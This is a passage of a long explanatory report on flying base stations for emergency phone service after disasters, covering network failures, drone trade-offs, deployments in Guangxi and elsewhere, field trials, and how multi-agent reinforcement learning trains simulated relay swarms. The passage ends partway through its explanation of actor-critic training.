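# Learned drone swarms for emergency communications: trials, certification and responsibility for failures

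## What a flying phone network does and where learning enters

An aerial base station is a drone that carries the radio equipment of a mobile phone mast. Phone companies and emergency services fly these drones when a disaster has put masts on the ground out of service, so that people can call for help and rescue teams can talk to one another. They did this after the 2023 wildfires on Maui and over flooded parts of Guangxi in southern China. One drone covers a limited area, so a larger disaster needs several, and a person or program must then decide where each one goes, which phones it serves and how it passes their calls on. Engineers normally write the rules for these decisions by hand or compute the answers with optimisation software. Many researchers now propose training software to make the decisions through trial and error in simulation.

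### How a call travels, and where a disaster cuts it

*Mobile networks explained*, a guide from the Australian operator Telstra, divides the path of a call into the phone, the radio signal, the base station on its mast, the backhaul and the core network. Backhaul is the link between a base station and the rest of the network, usually an optical fibre or a microwave beam. The core is the set of central computers that check who is calling and route the call. If the other person is also on a mobile, the call then travels through a second backhaul link and base station to reach their phone. When a caller moves, the network hands the call over from one base station to the next. Neighbouring base stations also have to share a small number of radio channels. According to Tarang Sanchar, the Indian government's information site on mobile masts, operators reuse channels by turning down the power until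 adjoining cells barely overlap.

All of this has to work at the same time. After the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, the telecommunications engineer Héctor Esteban González pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Why telecommunications were so vulnerable during the blackout* (2025) that even if a phone can reach a battery-powered base station, the message may not get through because a router in another district has no electricity.

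Electricity is the usual weak point. A typical site draws around 11.5 kilowatts, and most of Telstra's sites have batteries for 3 to 12 hours. Britain has less in reserve: the regulator Ofcom estimated in *Mobile RAN power resilience* (2025) that about 20% of mast sites could run for at least an hour without mains power and 5% for at least six. When Super Typhoon Sinlaku struck Guam and the Northern Marianas in April 2026, 238 of 439 cell sites were out, and operators put 236 of those down to power and two to damage, according to the FCC's *Communications Status Report for Areas Impacted by Super Typhoon Sinlaku* (2026). (The FCC is the US communications regulator.)

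Hurricane Helene left a different pattern in the mountains of North Carolina, where 707 of 1,452 cell sites were still out five days after landfall. The FCC's *Communications Status Report for Areas Impacted by Hurricane Helene* (2024) attributes 338 of these outages to power, 303 to "transport" (a broken connection between the site and the rest of the network) and only three to damage at the site. Site counts are a rough guide to what people experience, since cells overlap and a neighbour can sometimes fill a gap, but the split between causes matters for anyone planning to send a drone. The 2024 Noto earthquake in Japan combined the two main causes. Long power cuts and landslides across the cable routes put 839 base stations out of service, according to the communications ministry's *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2024).

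A phone network's core can also fail. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, used signal data from Portuguese phones to study the Iberian blackout. More than 90% of subscribers to one operator, DIGI, lost all signal within four hours, and access stayed severely impaired for over a day, probably because DIGI's core in Lisbon failed.

A replacement has to do something different for each of these faults. If the mast has only lost power, a generator will restore it, and a drone is useful until a crew can get there. If a landslide has cut the fibre, the drone has to bring its own backhaul. The operator KDDI did this for ground stations in Noto by connecting them through Starlink satellites, though satellite links generally carry much less traffic than fibre. If the core is out of reach, the drone needs its own. *An Independent UAV-Based Mobile Base Station* (2025) describes a prototype,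 built by Korean engineers, that sets up a complete small network in the air. They expected it to serve at most 100 subscribers, and only on devices registered in advance, such as those of a rescue team, so a resident trapped in a house could not use it. On ordinary British networks, by contrast, a phone that has lost its own operator can use any other available network to call 999.

Coverage should be restored quickly after a disaster, because phones run out of battery faster while they search for a signal. Zolich, Palma and colleagues cite research in which only a tenth of devices were still active a week after a disaster (*Wi-Fi based Telecommunication Infrastructure Delivered as a Service by UAV*).

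### What the aircraft trade

A multirotor hovers on several propellers. Its tethered version takes power through a cable from the ground and can stay up as long as the generator has fuel; SoftBank flew one in Noto. The cable also provides a good backhaul link. But the aircraft can move only as far as the cable and the surroundings of its ground station allow, as *Aerial Base Stations Deployment in 6G Cellular Networks using Tethered Drones* (2019) points out. Kamesh Namuduri, an engineer at the University of North Texas, rejected a drone with a 150-metre tether for this reason. In IEEE Spectrum's *When Disaster Strikes, Flying Cell Towers Could Aid Search and Rescue* (2017), Namuduri noted that a van with a generator can get only to places that truck-mounted masts already reach.

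A free-flying multirotor can go over the landslide, but not for long. Most commercial drones of that time flew for under 45 minutes, and those below 25 kilograms could lift about 2 kilograms. Namuduri's team found a base station of that weight which, from 120 metres up and on a quarter of a watt, covered phones within 2 kilometres. The DJI S900, a type common in wireless research, flies for 18 minutes, according to *UAV Energy Consumption Models for Wireless Systems Research* (2026). A drone that flies for 45 minutes and then charges for 90 can hold its position a third of the time, so covering one position takes three drones even without breakdowns. *HAPS through the Lens of Satellites and UAVs* (2026) uses the term "fleet multiplier" for the number of platforms needed to keep up coverage through planned and unplanned outages.

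Wings need much less energy than rotors to hold an aircraft up, so some drones take off vertically and then cruise like an aeroplane. The Chinese E40H, for example, has a payload of 50 kilograms, ten hours' endurance and a ceiling of 1,000 metres, according to Zhongshan Daily's *ZS firm granted world's 1st hybrid VTOL fixed-wing airworthiness certificate* (2026). The empty aircraft weighs 100 kilograms and may take off at no more than 150, so the fuel presumably comes out of the 50, and a ten-hour flight leaves less for radio equipment.

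A fixed-wing drone also has to circle, and its signal changes as it does. Zolich and colleagues flew a small one in circles at 100 metres and held video calls through it over Wi-Fi. A motor tilted its antennas to offset the bank of the wings. The connection was fastest when the circle was centred on the ground receiver. When the circle was shifted to one side, the data rate sometimes fell so low that even the sound might have dropped out.

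Drones of all sizes fly for between half an hour and 34 hours at a time, while solar or hydrogen aircraft, balloons and airships in the stratosphere, at 17 to 27 kilometres, stay up for days to months. The Zephyr S, a 75-kilogram aircraft, can fly for more than two months. A higher base station has more ground in view, but its signal arrives weaker, as the Korean team found when they simulated theirs at 100, 300 and 500 metres. Everyone in the wider cell also has to share the same radio channels.

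### What the software decides

The lowest layer of software keeps the aircraft level. An autopilot reads the motion sensors and corrects the motors or control surfaces many times a second, using control rules that engineers wrote and tuned by hand. Researchers have trained neural networks for this job, but the hand-written rules work well, and an error can bring the aircraft down almost at once. 3GPP (2023), the body that writes the standards for mobile networks, distinguishes "direct stick steering" of a drone from "steer to waypoints", in which the controller sends positions to fly to. A learned system that chooses positions can work in the second way and leave motor control to the autopilot.

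Hand-written rules also normally handle collision avoidance. They set a minimum distance and prescribe a turn or climb, for example, sometimes with an optimiser to find the most efficient detour. Drones need to know where the others are to follow these rules, and 3GPP requires support for drones that broadcast to their neighbours at least ten times a second, over distances of up to 600 metres. Learning might be used where many aircraft fly close together and simple rules leave them blocking one another, but a mistake there can cause a crash that drops wreckage on people.

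Placing the aircraft is the most popular candidate for learning, and optimisation is the incumbent. *A Survey of UAV Communication Networks* (2026) covers a method that plans by shortest-path search and can struggle when obstacles move. It also includes one modelled on foraging bees, which becomes more complex as users are added. A recent example of what learning has to beat comes from Choi and Li (2026), in *Dynamic Active Fleet Sizing of Heterogeneous UAV Relays for Post-Disaster Communication Networks*. They divide the disaster area into zones. In each zone the load on the drones is proportional to

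max(demand − capacity of the surviving ground network, 0),

so it shrinks to nothing as repairs proceed. At every step their program looks ahead, works out how many tethered and free-flying drones each zone should have, given batteries, charging times and backhaul, and then repeats the calculation with fresh data. The problem is convex, which means a solver cannot get stuck on a solution that is best only among its near neighbours. No such guarantee comes with a trained neural network.

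But Choi and Li get that property by simplifying the problem. They approximate the radio relay with straight-line segments and decide how many drones each zone gets, not their exact positions. Choosing exact positions while drones interfere with one another and people move about is much harder. The case for learning is strongest there, because the slow computation happens beforehand, in training, and each drone in flight needs only a quick calculation from what it can observe. Both approaches are still limited by the backhaul. Once the link out of a zone is full, another drone over that zone adds little, however well the software places it.

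Radio software in each base station decides from moment to moment which users get which channels, mostly by hand-written scheduling rules, and operators use optimisation to plan channels across many stations. Learning is plausible here because interference changes whenever a drone moves. Handover usually follows a hand-written rule that switches a call once another station's signal has been stronger by a set margin for a set time. In a flying network, a person standing still may need a handover because the base station is leaving to recharge. The relevant clause of the 3GPP standard *Requirements for UAV usages* requires means to start, stop and replace flying base stations, but does not specify how to time the change. A trained system might learn to start moving callers early. Mistakes in this timing would drop calls but would not bring down the aircraft.

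### Policies, rewards and swarms

A policy is the rule that turns what a drone observes into its next action. The observation might consist of its position, its battery level, the phones it can hear and the distance to its neighbours; the action might be "fly 50 metres north" or "take over these ten users". In the research on learned coordination the policy is usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains it by trial and error. After each action a simulator returns a number, the reward, for instance the count of connected phones minus a charge for energy. Training adjusts the network so that actions which led to higher totals become more likely. Formally, it seeks the policy with the highest expected value of

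r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The choice of reward is a human decision with consequences. A policy that earns one point per connected phone may learn to hover over the crowded town and abandon three farms up the valley.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents, here drones, learn to act together. This is harder than training one drone because the best place for each depends on where the others go, and the others keep changing their behaviour as they learn. If the drones share one reward, it is also unclear whose action earned it.

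A fleet is any group of drones flown for one mission. It is a swarm if the drones adjust to one another without a person directing each one. This definition does not depend on learning. Drones that follow hand-written spacing rules can form a swarm, and a trained policy can run on one ground computer that sends orders to a whole fleet.

### Five relays and a spare

A relay passes a signal on between two nodes that cannot reach each other. Suppose five drones form a chain over a mountain road, each works 95% of the time, and their failures are independent. The chain works only when all five do:

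0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

A phone link made up of five fairly dependable aircraft is therefore down for more than five hours a day. How much a spare aircraft helps depends on where it can go.

| Arrangement | Drones | Link works | Average time lost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain with no spare | 5 | 77.4% | 5.4 hours |
| Spare fixed beside one relay | 6 | 81.2% | 4.5 hours |
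| Spare that can fill any gap | 6 | 96.7% | 47 minutes |
| Every relay doubled | 10 | 98.8% | 18 minutes |
| Two spares that can fill any gap | 7 | 99.6% | 5 minutes |

The third row is the chance that at least five of six drones are working, which is 0.95⁶ + 6 × 0.95⁵ × 0.05. Seven drones that can stand in for one another do better than ten in fixed pairs, and this is the best argument for coordination, learned or not. The figures somewhat overstate the benefit because they assume that the other drones notice a failure at once and that a spare reaches the gap instantly.

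They also depend heavily on the assumption that drones fail independently. If a storm grounds every aircraft 2% of the time, the link cannot be available more than 98% of the time, however many spares there are. A satellite terminal that works 95% of the time lowers the 96.7% in the third row to 92%. Drones that all run the same trained policy also share its mistakes, so an unfamiliar situation that causes one to err may cause them all to err at once.

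### Two kinds of failure

Drones that carry base stations can hurt people if equipment falls or, worse, if they collide with a rescue helicopter. In one of Namuduri's tests, the base station came loose from its drone, fell 120 metres and shattered.

The other failure is that people lose the service they rely on. Respondents to Ofcom's consultation on power cuts were most concerned about emergency calls. They also worried that frail people's personal alarms would not reach their monitoring centre, that relatives would be unable to find one another, and that local councils would lose the ordinary phones they use to coordinate their response. Service can fail without an accident. A drone whose satellite link is dead can still fly normally and give every phone beneath it full signal bars, while no call gets out of the valley.

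Preventing crashes can conflict with maintaining phone service. A drone that lands at the first strong gust protects people below but cuts off everyone it was serving. If it stays up on a weak battery, calls continue, but it may crash through a roof.

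## Flying base stations in disasters and field trials

In July 2026 Typhoon Maysak brought days of extreme rain to Guangxi. Several reservoirs overflowed, and on 6 July water breached the dam at Liulan, above the villages of Hengzhou. State media first reported 39 deaths in the region. By 21 August the count had risen to 159, with ten people still missing, according to AFP's *Death toll from south China floods jumps to 159* (2026). The damage to the phone network was the worst in Guangxi's history. A Chengdu newspaper's report on the relief drones, 成都商报's *当“空中路由器”飞到村子上空* (2026), lists 8,303 base stations out of service and damage to more than 30,000 kilometres of optical cable and more than 90,000 poles. The station count is cumulative, so some stations may have been restored before others failed.

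### Five crews in Guangxi

Xu Chang, an official in the emergency bureau of Zhongshan in neighbouring Guangdong, told the newspaper that the loss of phone service delayed the rescue. Residents could not report who was trapped or hurt. The command post had to rely on word of mouth from village officials, and fire crews and supply trucks lost time on the road because they had no exact locations.

Guangdong sent five hybrid E40H drones, with 26 technicians and ten vehicles. The province had bought 15 of the drones in 2024, one for each of 15 cities. The two crews nearest the border left on the evening of 6 July and reached a motorway service area in Binyang county at two in the morning. When the rain eased, they assembled a drone on open ground and flew it that night. Three more crews followed on 8 July and set up at a primary school near Qinzhou, the Hengzhou city government and a secondary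 school outside Guigang.

Late that night the Guigang crew received an order to go to Shishe, a village whose roughly two thousand residents had been out of contact for over 48 hours. A village official led them through mud-filled lanes, and the drive, normally 20 minutes, took two hours. The crew set up a satellite receiver on the ground, adjusted the base station on the aircraft and launched it. Soon afterwards phones in the village showed the network name "National Emergency Communications", and people queued beside the launch site to call their relatives.

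The aircraft carries a 4G base station and circles at 300 to 1,000 metres. A satellite link connects the base station to the phone companies' core networks, so ordinary phones can use it, unlike the Korean prototype.

Between 6 and 12 July the five crews worked at eight sites. They logged 487 minutes of flight and 1,205 minutes of base-station service. Phones connected 16,597 times, and people made 1,192 calls. These figures are unusually detailed for a disaster deployment.

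The first question is how eight hours of flight produced twenty hours of service, since a base station can serve people from the air only while its aircraft is flying. The newspaper doesn't explain this. The crews may have left the equipment running after landing, which a German prototype described below can do. They may also have counted the same minutes once for each phone company they served, or the flight total may leave out some flights. The explanation matters because a base station in a school playground reaches far fewer people than one at 300 metres, so service time on the ground is little evidence of what drones can do.

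Either way, twenty hours over eight sites is only about two and a half hours per site in a week, or 2% of the time if a village went without its mast for five days. The newspaper describes crews working in shifts day and night, yet each aircraft flew for an average of only 97 minutes in seven days, although the E40H can stay up for ten hours. Rain is a likely reason, since the E40H can fly in strong wind but only in light rain.

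The report also gives two very different figures for coverage. In one place the aircraft provides a signal within a radius of 50 kilometres; in another, phones within 2 kilometres can connect. The areas of the two circles are

π × 50² ≈ 7,850 km² and π × 2² ≈ 13 km²,

so one is more than six hundred times the other. The smaller figure comes from Zhou Zhuo, the engineer who looked after the aircraft in Guangxi, and refers specifically to phones. The larger one probably describes the radio link that carries commands and video between the aircraft and its crew. Published figures for a bigger Chinese drone, the Wing Loong, show a similar gap: it restores ordinary mobile coverage over about 50 square kilometres but supports a voice and video network for rescuers over 15,000. Anyone planning how many aircraft a flood needs should use the smaller kind of figure.

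The Chinese wording counts the 16,597 connections as events, so a phone that loses the signal and reconnects counts twice. The number of people must be lower, perhaps much lower. There was roughly one call per minute of service and one per fourteen connections. Many residents may have sent messages through an app instead, which the call total would presumably miss. Xu said demand jumped when the signal first appeared and then gradually fell. If that is typical, even a short flight can let most people report that they are alive, though it cannot help someone who falls ill after the aircraft has gone.

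### The larger aircraft over Hengzhou

The Ministry of Emergency Management also sent two Wing Loong drones at Guangxi's request. These fixed-wing aircraft have a wingspan of over 20 metres and need a runway, but they can fly in from another province. They left Jingmen, in Hubei, at 5:30 am on 7 July and were over the flooded townships of Hengzhou three hours later, according to *“翼龙”无人机再赴广西救灾 全域场景适配能力持续检验* in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报. They restored the public network there and sent emergency text messages. *科学技術による救援 「翼竜」ドローンが広西の被災地に通信サービスを提供* (2026), from 人民網日本語版, the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, uses the phrase "without rest". If that is literal, both drones were still flying over the area in some kind of relay on 8 July.

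It is unclear how many people the two aircraft reached. 证券时报 reported a little over 180 connections by the afternoon of 7 July. Three days later, China Daily's *Unmanned emergency solutions save lives* (2026) described these as "more than 180 users". A post by the technology site 快科技, *广西洪水救援黑科技 这次无人机立大功了* (2026), reported that 8,000 people connected through the same aircraft on the evening of the 7th. The post cites no source, and the two newspapers agree on the number, though one counts connections and the other users. 180 is therefore the safer figure, but it covers only the first hours of the operation. It is also small for aircraft of this size, perhaps because few people below still had a charged phone.

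China Mobile's Guangxi branch flew its own satellite-linked base station at Yunbiao, one of the worst-hit towns, according to the state broadcaster's *视频丨无人机搜救、空中通信保障 科技助力广西防汛抢险* (央视新闻, 2026). The company also used more than 30 automated drone docks to survey roads and reservoirs. The broadcaster gave no figures for the base station's flying time or users.

### From Puerto Rico to Hurricane Helene

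After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, a quarter of the population still had no mobile service at the end of October. AT&T brought in a "Flying COW" (for "cell on wings"), a small unmanned helicopter on a cable that served as a flying base station. It weighed 25 pounds (11 kilograms), could lift 30 pounds, and hovered at up to 550 feet (about 170 metres) for as long as 14 hours. One optical fibre in the cable carried phone traffic and another carried flight commands. A small onboard battery let it land if the cable broke.

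AT&T placed its Flying COW drone near San Juan, at the edge of the area that still had coverage, to extend service to as many people as possible. This is sensible where the surviving network can supply the backhaul, but it favours people near a working mast over those farthest from one. Smithsonian magazine's *Flying COW Helps Puerto Rico Get Its Phone Service Back* reports that the equipment could serve up to 8,000 users at once, but does not say how many people used it. Art Pregler, the head of AT&T's drone programme, told the magazine that the aircraft was "still considered experimental". Google's Loon balloons also provided service over the island.

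The Wing Loong's first disaster deployment came in July 2021, when floods hit Henan province. It took four and a half hours to reach Gongyi city and entered the blacked-out area around Mihe Town at 18:21, according to Seetao's *Pterosaur UAV helps restore mobile phone signals in disaster areas*. It stayed for five hours. *China Deploys Drone to Restore Communications During Flood Disaster* (McNabb, 2021), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that more than 3,600 China Mobile customers connected. China Mobile texted every phone in the area to say that the service was temporary and that people should contact their relatives soon. On a second flight, the drone served a hospital in Zhengzhou where more than 1,800 people were trapped.

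The flight in took almost as long as the service. Long flights there and back use up much of a single aircraft's endurance, and the phones below lose service when it leaves. The ministry has since spread smaller aircraft more widely. According to GMT8 Press' *Two departments transferred emergency communication drones and other equipment* (2025), it sent six communications drones to floods in northern China in July 2025, after a monitoring system had shown which townships' masts had stopped working. Some were fixed-wing and some were hybrids like the E40H. Provinces have bought E40H and similar aircraft under a national bond programme that began in 2023.

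Japan and the United States have mostly relied on aircraft that stay close to a ground crew. After the Noto earthquake of January 2024, SoftBank flew a tethered drone over part of Wajima to relay the company's signal within a radius of several kilometres. SoftBank News' *Behind the Scenes* describes the aircraft as quick to set up and able to run for long periods, but gives no figures for flight hours or users.

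After Hurricane Helene in September 2024, AT&T flew its drones in eight cities (AT&T, 2024). It put three over Mitchell County, in the North Carolina mountains, and extended its flights into the night for the first time in that operation. AT&T reported where the drones flew, but not how long they stayed up or how many calls they carried.

### Satellites, ships and trailers

In each of these disasters, drones were a small part of the effort. For Noto, *Initiatives for Securing Communications during Disasters* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists about 100 mobile and vehicle-mounted base stations and about 200 generators and power-supply vehicles. Phone companies also provided 660 satellite internet units, mainly to evacuation centres, and the ministry lent out 102 satellite phones. DOCOMO and KDDI put base stations on a cable-laying ship, the *Kizuna*,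 and operated them off a stretch of the Wajima coast that repair crews could not reach by land.

Snow and landslides kept SoftBank's base-station trucks from reaching many sites, so its staff carried in portable satellite antennas and generators by hand and used them to restart masts that were still standing. This is often better than using a drone, because the mast is already in the right place, has its full set of antennas and does not have to land. SoftBank had more than 500 people working on the peninsula. The phone companies finished most of the emergency repairs by 17 January, except in places cut off by landslides, so a drone in Noto was most useful for about two weeks.

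After Hurricane Helene, AT&T sent trucks with satellite links and portable base stations to hospitals, fire departments and emergency centres. By 10 October, its emergency teams had answered more than 170 requests from public bodies. The company had restored more than 60% of the affected sites by 30 September, four days after landfall, but warned that the Carolinas would take considerably longer. It sent three drones to one county in the Carolinas, where repairs were slowest.

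In Henan, China Unicom alone had 8,773 damaged base stations and sent 818 vehicles, 3,460 staff and 38 satellite phones, according to Global Times. Ground equipment also far outnumbered drones in 2026. Figures from China's industry ministry, relayed by the investor service Webull, show 27 drones in use by noon on 12 July, alongside 24,000 emergency vehicles and 31,000 generators, with 11,000 base stations back in service. Those totals cover two typhoons and several provinces, with no breakdown of which drones carried base stations.

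The best comparison for Guangxi is with a team of about 40 repairers from China Mobile's Guizhou branch. They worked in 36-degree heat, often until after midnight, feeling for buried cable in the mud by hand and cleaning and drying waterlogged equipment before switching it back on. By 16 July they had repaired 96 breaks in the fibre and restored 36 base stations serving more than 20,000 people, according to the company's report on Xinhua's website, *贵州移动跨省驰援广西打通通信“生命线”* (新华网, 2026). They also delivered five backpack base stations with satellite links to Guigang. A team of 44 from the Yunnan branch reached Hengzhou and Binyang on 11 July with 17 generators and two communications vehicles, according to *云南移动驰援广西防汛救灾 筑牢通信保障防线* (管 and 杨, 2026).

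The repairers' 20,000 people and the drones' 16,597 connections measure different things. A repaired mast works day and night once it has power and a cable, while a drone site in Guangxi had service for two and a half hours on average. The drones' advantage was speed, as the first E40H was flying in the early hours of 7 July, four days before the Yunnan crews arrived.

The case for drones is weaker against the backpack stations. In Shishe the drone crew had to drive to the village and set up a satellite receiver there. A backpack station could have travelled in the same vehicle and stayed for days. Being so low, it would have covered less ground, and a village of scattered farms might have needed several, but it would have kept working through heavy rain. An aircraft has the greatest advantage where nobody can get in. The E40H has a range of over 800 kilometres and could in principle have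 flown to Shishe from the school outside Guigang, but the newspaper does not explain why the crew drove.

Alternatives to low-flying drones are also improving. CGTN (2026) reported that in May 2026 China launched a national emergency communications platform whose equipment includes base stations on vehicles and ships. The Japanese ministry is working with phone companies on services that link ordinary smartphones directly to satellites or to aircraft in the stratosphere. If those services can carry voice calls indoors and in steep valleys, there will be fewer places where a low-flying drone is the only way to reach a phone.

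### Trials with runners, robots and rescuers

Staged trials allow measurements that nobody has time to make during a flood. The largest recent one with members of the public took place at a trail race in the Brdy hills of the Czech Republic in 2026. Deutsche Telekom, its Czech subsidiary and the manufacturer Primoco flew two fixed-wing drones in turn, so that one always served the course while the other refuelled. The drones flew at an altitude of 2 to 3 kilometres and covered up to 20 square kilometres. Kassis Krause reports in *Mobile connectivity from the sky* that about 1,900 runners stayed connected throughout and that calls continued when one aircraft took over from the other. Each aircraft had its own satellite link to the core network and needed no ground station.

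This is the best evidence so far that a small fleet can keep a service running for longer than any one aircraft can fly, but it comes from a company's press release. Telekom did not publish how many changeovers there were, how many calls dropped during them, or how many of the runners used their phones. The highest data rate was 100 megabits per second. Shared equally among 1,900 people, that is about 53 kilobits per second each, enough for a phone call but not for video. In practice many would get less, since the top rate is usually available only where the signal is strong.

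The race was also much easier than a disaster. The organisers knew the course in advance, and a portable mast served the start and finish, where the crowd was thickest. Both aircraft were working, so the crews could plan each changeover. If the aircraft on duty fails while its partner is on the ground, the phones relying on it lose service until the partner is back in position. Keeping a third aircraft ready would shorten that gap, but the trial did not include one. Primoco's chief executive, Ladislav Semetkovský, nevertheless said the pair could provide "continuous 24/7 service".

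Researchers from Oulu and Tokyo tested a single drone with its own 5G base station and satellite equipment at a test site in northern Finland. They took it there because Japanese rules restrict 5G transmission from the air. 6G Flagship's *Researchers from the University of Oulu and the University of Tokyo demonstrate* reports stable coverage at several altitudes and in simulated emergencies, but gives no distances, data rates or number of phones. The researchers call it a proof of concept, and their next steps include procedures for using it in a real disaster.

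In Germany, the AMADEUS project built a complete small 5G network, including the core, into an 18-kilogram box carried by a heavy-lift drone. At Schönhagen airfield, researchers in a command post used the network to steer a search robot while a second drone sent live video over it. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Connected in a Crisis* reports that the drone keeps powering the box after landing. This is relevant to the Guangxi figures because it means service can last longer than the flight. A drone forced down by a gust can also still serve the people around it. The designers built AMADEUS for rescuers, though, and the demonstration did not test whether residents could use it to call for help.

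Tethered systems are the closest to routine use. In New South Wales, the NSW Telco Authority and its partners put a 4G base station, a Wi-Fi point and a repeater for rescuers' radios on a heavy-lift drone. A cable connected the drone to a Starlink terminal and a small core network on the ground. The system covered a radius of up to 3 kilometres in dense bush, according to the authority's *Sky-based mobile networks enabled by drones set to transform critical communication*. The demonstration combined the phone service a lost walker would use with the radio system searchers use. In most other trials, engineers tested only one of these.

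Vodafone Romania and the mountain rescue service Salvamont have developed a similar system for valleys without coverage. An all-terrain vehicle tows the ground unit on a trailer, according to Telecompaper's *Vodafone Romania deploys drone-based mobile coverage for mountain rescue operations*. This suits searches for missing people, where rescuers already know roughly which valley to search and can drive most of the way.

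### What nobody counted

Most of these figures come from the companies and agencies that flew the aircraft, or from newspapers that interviewed them. The figures aren't necessarily false, but the operators are usually the only people who hold the records, and they decide what to publish. AT&T, for example, names the cities it flew in but leaves out the hours. The Puerto Rico figure is a capacity, the Henan figure is a number of customers, and the Guangdong figure is a number of connections, so adding them up or using them to rank the deployments would be meaningless.

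No one compared places that had a drone with similar places that did not. The people of Shishe clearly benefited when their phone service returned after two days, but we don't know how much sooner help reached them as a result. Some villages without a drone got a backpack station, a repaired cable or a messenger in a boat, and some of those may have done just as well. A fair comparison would be difficult because emergency managers send drones to the places in greatest need, where results are likely to be worse with or without a drone. Managers could still record when each village lost service, when someone asked for a drone, when the first call went through and when service stopped again.

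None of the accounts of the disasters or the trials gives the number of people who dialled for help and the number who got through. These are the most useful missing figures for judging an emergency service. Connection counts are less useful because they rise when a phone drops off the network and rejoins, so an unstable service can look busier than a stable one.

Failures of the aircraft are just as hard to find. One crash in Guangxi became public only because a reporter happened to interview a witness, and the aircraft was a farm drone, not a base station. Lu Guojie, a volunteer pilot, told the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, in *广西横州洪灾一线，助力打通空中救援通道的无人机飞手* (2026), that he had seen it hovering near Liulan when it developed a fault in the rain and came down in a field 100 metres away. He then used his own drone to lift it out. The manufacturer DJI offered free repairs for its farm and cargo drones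 damaged in the rescue, so it evidently expected more than one to be damaged. The volunteers' coordinators also delayed flights when the rain was too heavy, and a total of minutes flown does not include those delays.

The lack of reported crashes among flying base stations is therefore weak evidence that none happened, and it doesn't show how often crews landed early, stayed on the ground or lost their satellite link.

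### Who chose where to fly

The table sets out how each aircraft came to be where it was, as far as the operators and reporters describe it.

| Deployment or trial | Aircraft | Published measure of use | Who or what set the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Tethered helicopter | Capacity of 8,000 users | AT&T staff, at the edge of working coverage |
| Henan, 2021 | Wing Loong | Over 3,600 customers in 5 hours | Ministry chose the area; flight path not explained |
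| Noto, 2024 | Tethered multirotor | None | SoftBank staff, within reach of the cable |
| Helene, 2024 | "Flying COWs" | Eight cities | AT&T's drone team; method not explained |
| Guangxi, 2026 | Five E40H | 16,597 connections, 1,192 calls | Officials chose the sites; crews planned routes on a computer |
| Guangxi, 2026 | Two Wing Loong | Over 180 connections at first | Ministry chose the area; flight path not explained |
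| Czech trail race, 2026 | Two fixed-wing, in turn | About 1,900 runners | Race course set the area; flight path not explained |
| Oulu and Tokyo | One drone | None | Test site; flight path not explained |
| AMADEUS | Heavy-lift drone | One robot and one video drone | Airfield demonstration; flight path not explained |
| New South Wales | Tethered multirotor | Radius of up to 3 km | Organisers, within reach of the cable |
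| Vodafone Romania | Tethered drone | None | Wherever rescuers can tow the trailer |

None of these accounts mentions learned coordination. Staff on the ground draw the E40H's route on a computer and send it to the aircraft, which follows it. With a tethered drone, there is little left to decide once the crew has parked. The accounts of the Wing Loong and Telekom flights don't describe how the circuits were planned, and a press release could easily leave out software. But a company that had relied on a trained policy to provide phone service to 1,900 people would probably have advertised it.

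The deployments also seldom required positioning many aircraft in the same area, which is the kind of problem that suits such software. In Guangxi, the five E40H crews served separate towns and villages, each aircraft had its own satellite link, and the newspaper describes no relaying between them. Telekom's two aircraft took turns flying the same course. Neither group was a swarm, since people decided where each aircraft went.

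The hard decisions were which aircraft to send and where to send them. Volunteers in Hengzhou matched requests to pilots by hand in a chat group, and when a girl who had had a fever for two days needed medicine, the organiser rang round until he found someone who could fly it in. Lu thought that dispatchers needed to understand the different aircraft, because a poor match could waste the time in which a rescue was possible. For the base stations, the most important choice was which village to serve next. Late on 8 July, someone decided that the Zhongshan crew should pack up and drive to Shishe, but the newspaper does not record why they chose it over the other villages that were still out of contact.

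## Simulated swarms that learn to place relays

Nobody in Guangxi had a trained policy for choosing between villages. Most of what engineers know about how such a policy would perform comes from simulators. These programs move a few drones and phone users around a square area, train a neural network for a million steps or more, and then count how many users the drones reach.

### The problem in symbols

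Researchers usually model the task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks under Jamming Atatcks* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five drones relay signals between five pairs of army vehicles. At each step t, the simulated world has a state sₜ, which lists every drone's position, remaining energy and time spent in place, along with the position of every vehicle. Each drone observes only its own position and energy, and the relative positions and signal strengths of the few vehicles nearest to it.

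The drone's policy uses that observation to pick one of 21 actions, each combining one of seven moves (including staying put) with one of three power levels. Five drones together have 21⁵, or about four million, possible combinations at every step. The simulator calculates the next state from the combination they pick and gives the team a single reward Rₜ. This reward is the sum of the data rates of all the vehicle pairs and a bonus for sharing the work, minus penalties for collision risk and energy use. Training looks for the policies with the highest expected total reward, discounted by γ at each step. Nguyen and colleagues set γ to 0.95, so a reward 14 steps away counts about half as much as one now.

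Some studies remove the limit on what a drone can observe, although that limit is a large part of the difficulty. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Communication and Control for Energy-Efficient UAV Swarms*, give every drone the positions of all users, reasoning that most phones have satellite positioning. But a phone that has lost its network cannot send its position to a drone.

### Training with a critic, flying without one

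Most of these researchers use centralised training with decentralised execution. They train two kinds of network. The actor is the policy that each drone will carry. The critic estimates V(s), the total reward the team can expect from state s onwards. The critic can use the full state because, during training, the whole world sits in one computer. A typical training loop runs like this:

1. Each simulated drone feeds its own observation to its actor and carries out the action that comes back.
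2. The simulator returns the team's reward and the next state.
3. The training program compares the result with the critic's forecast by computing the advantage, Aₜ = Rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).
4. If the advantage is positive, the program makes the actions that the drones just took more likely in similar situations. If it is negative, it makes them less likely.
5. The program moves the critic's forecast V(sₜ) closer to Rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁), and the loop starts again.

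Suppose the critic forecasts 50, and the team then earns 4 and reaches a state with a forecast of 52. With γ at 0.95, the advantage is 4 + 49.4 − 50 = 3.4, so the program makes the drones' actions more likely in future. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most popular algorithm in these studies, limits each update. In the version that Sun and colleagues use, an action gains no further credit once its probability has changed by 20%. The multi-agent form of PPO, MAPPO, is often the baseline for new methods.

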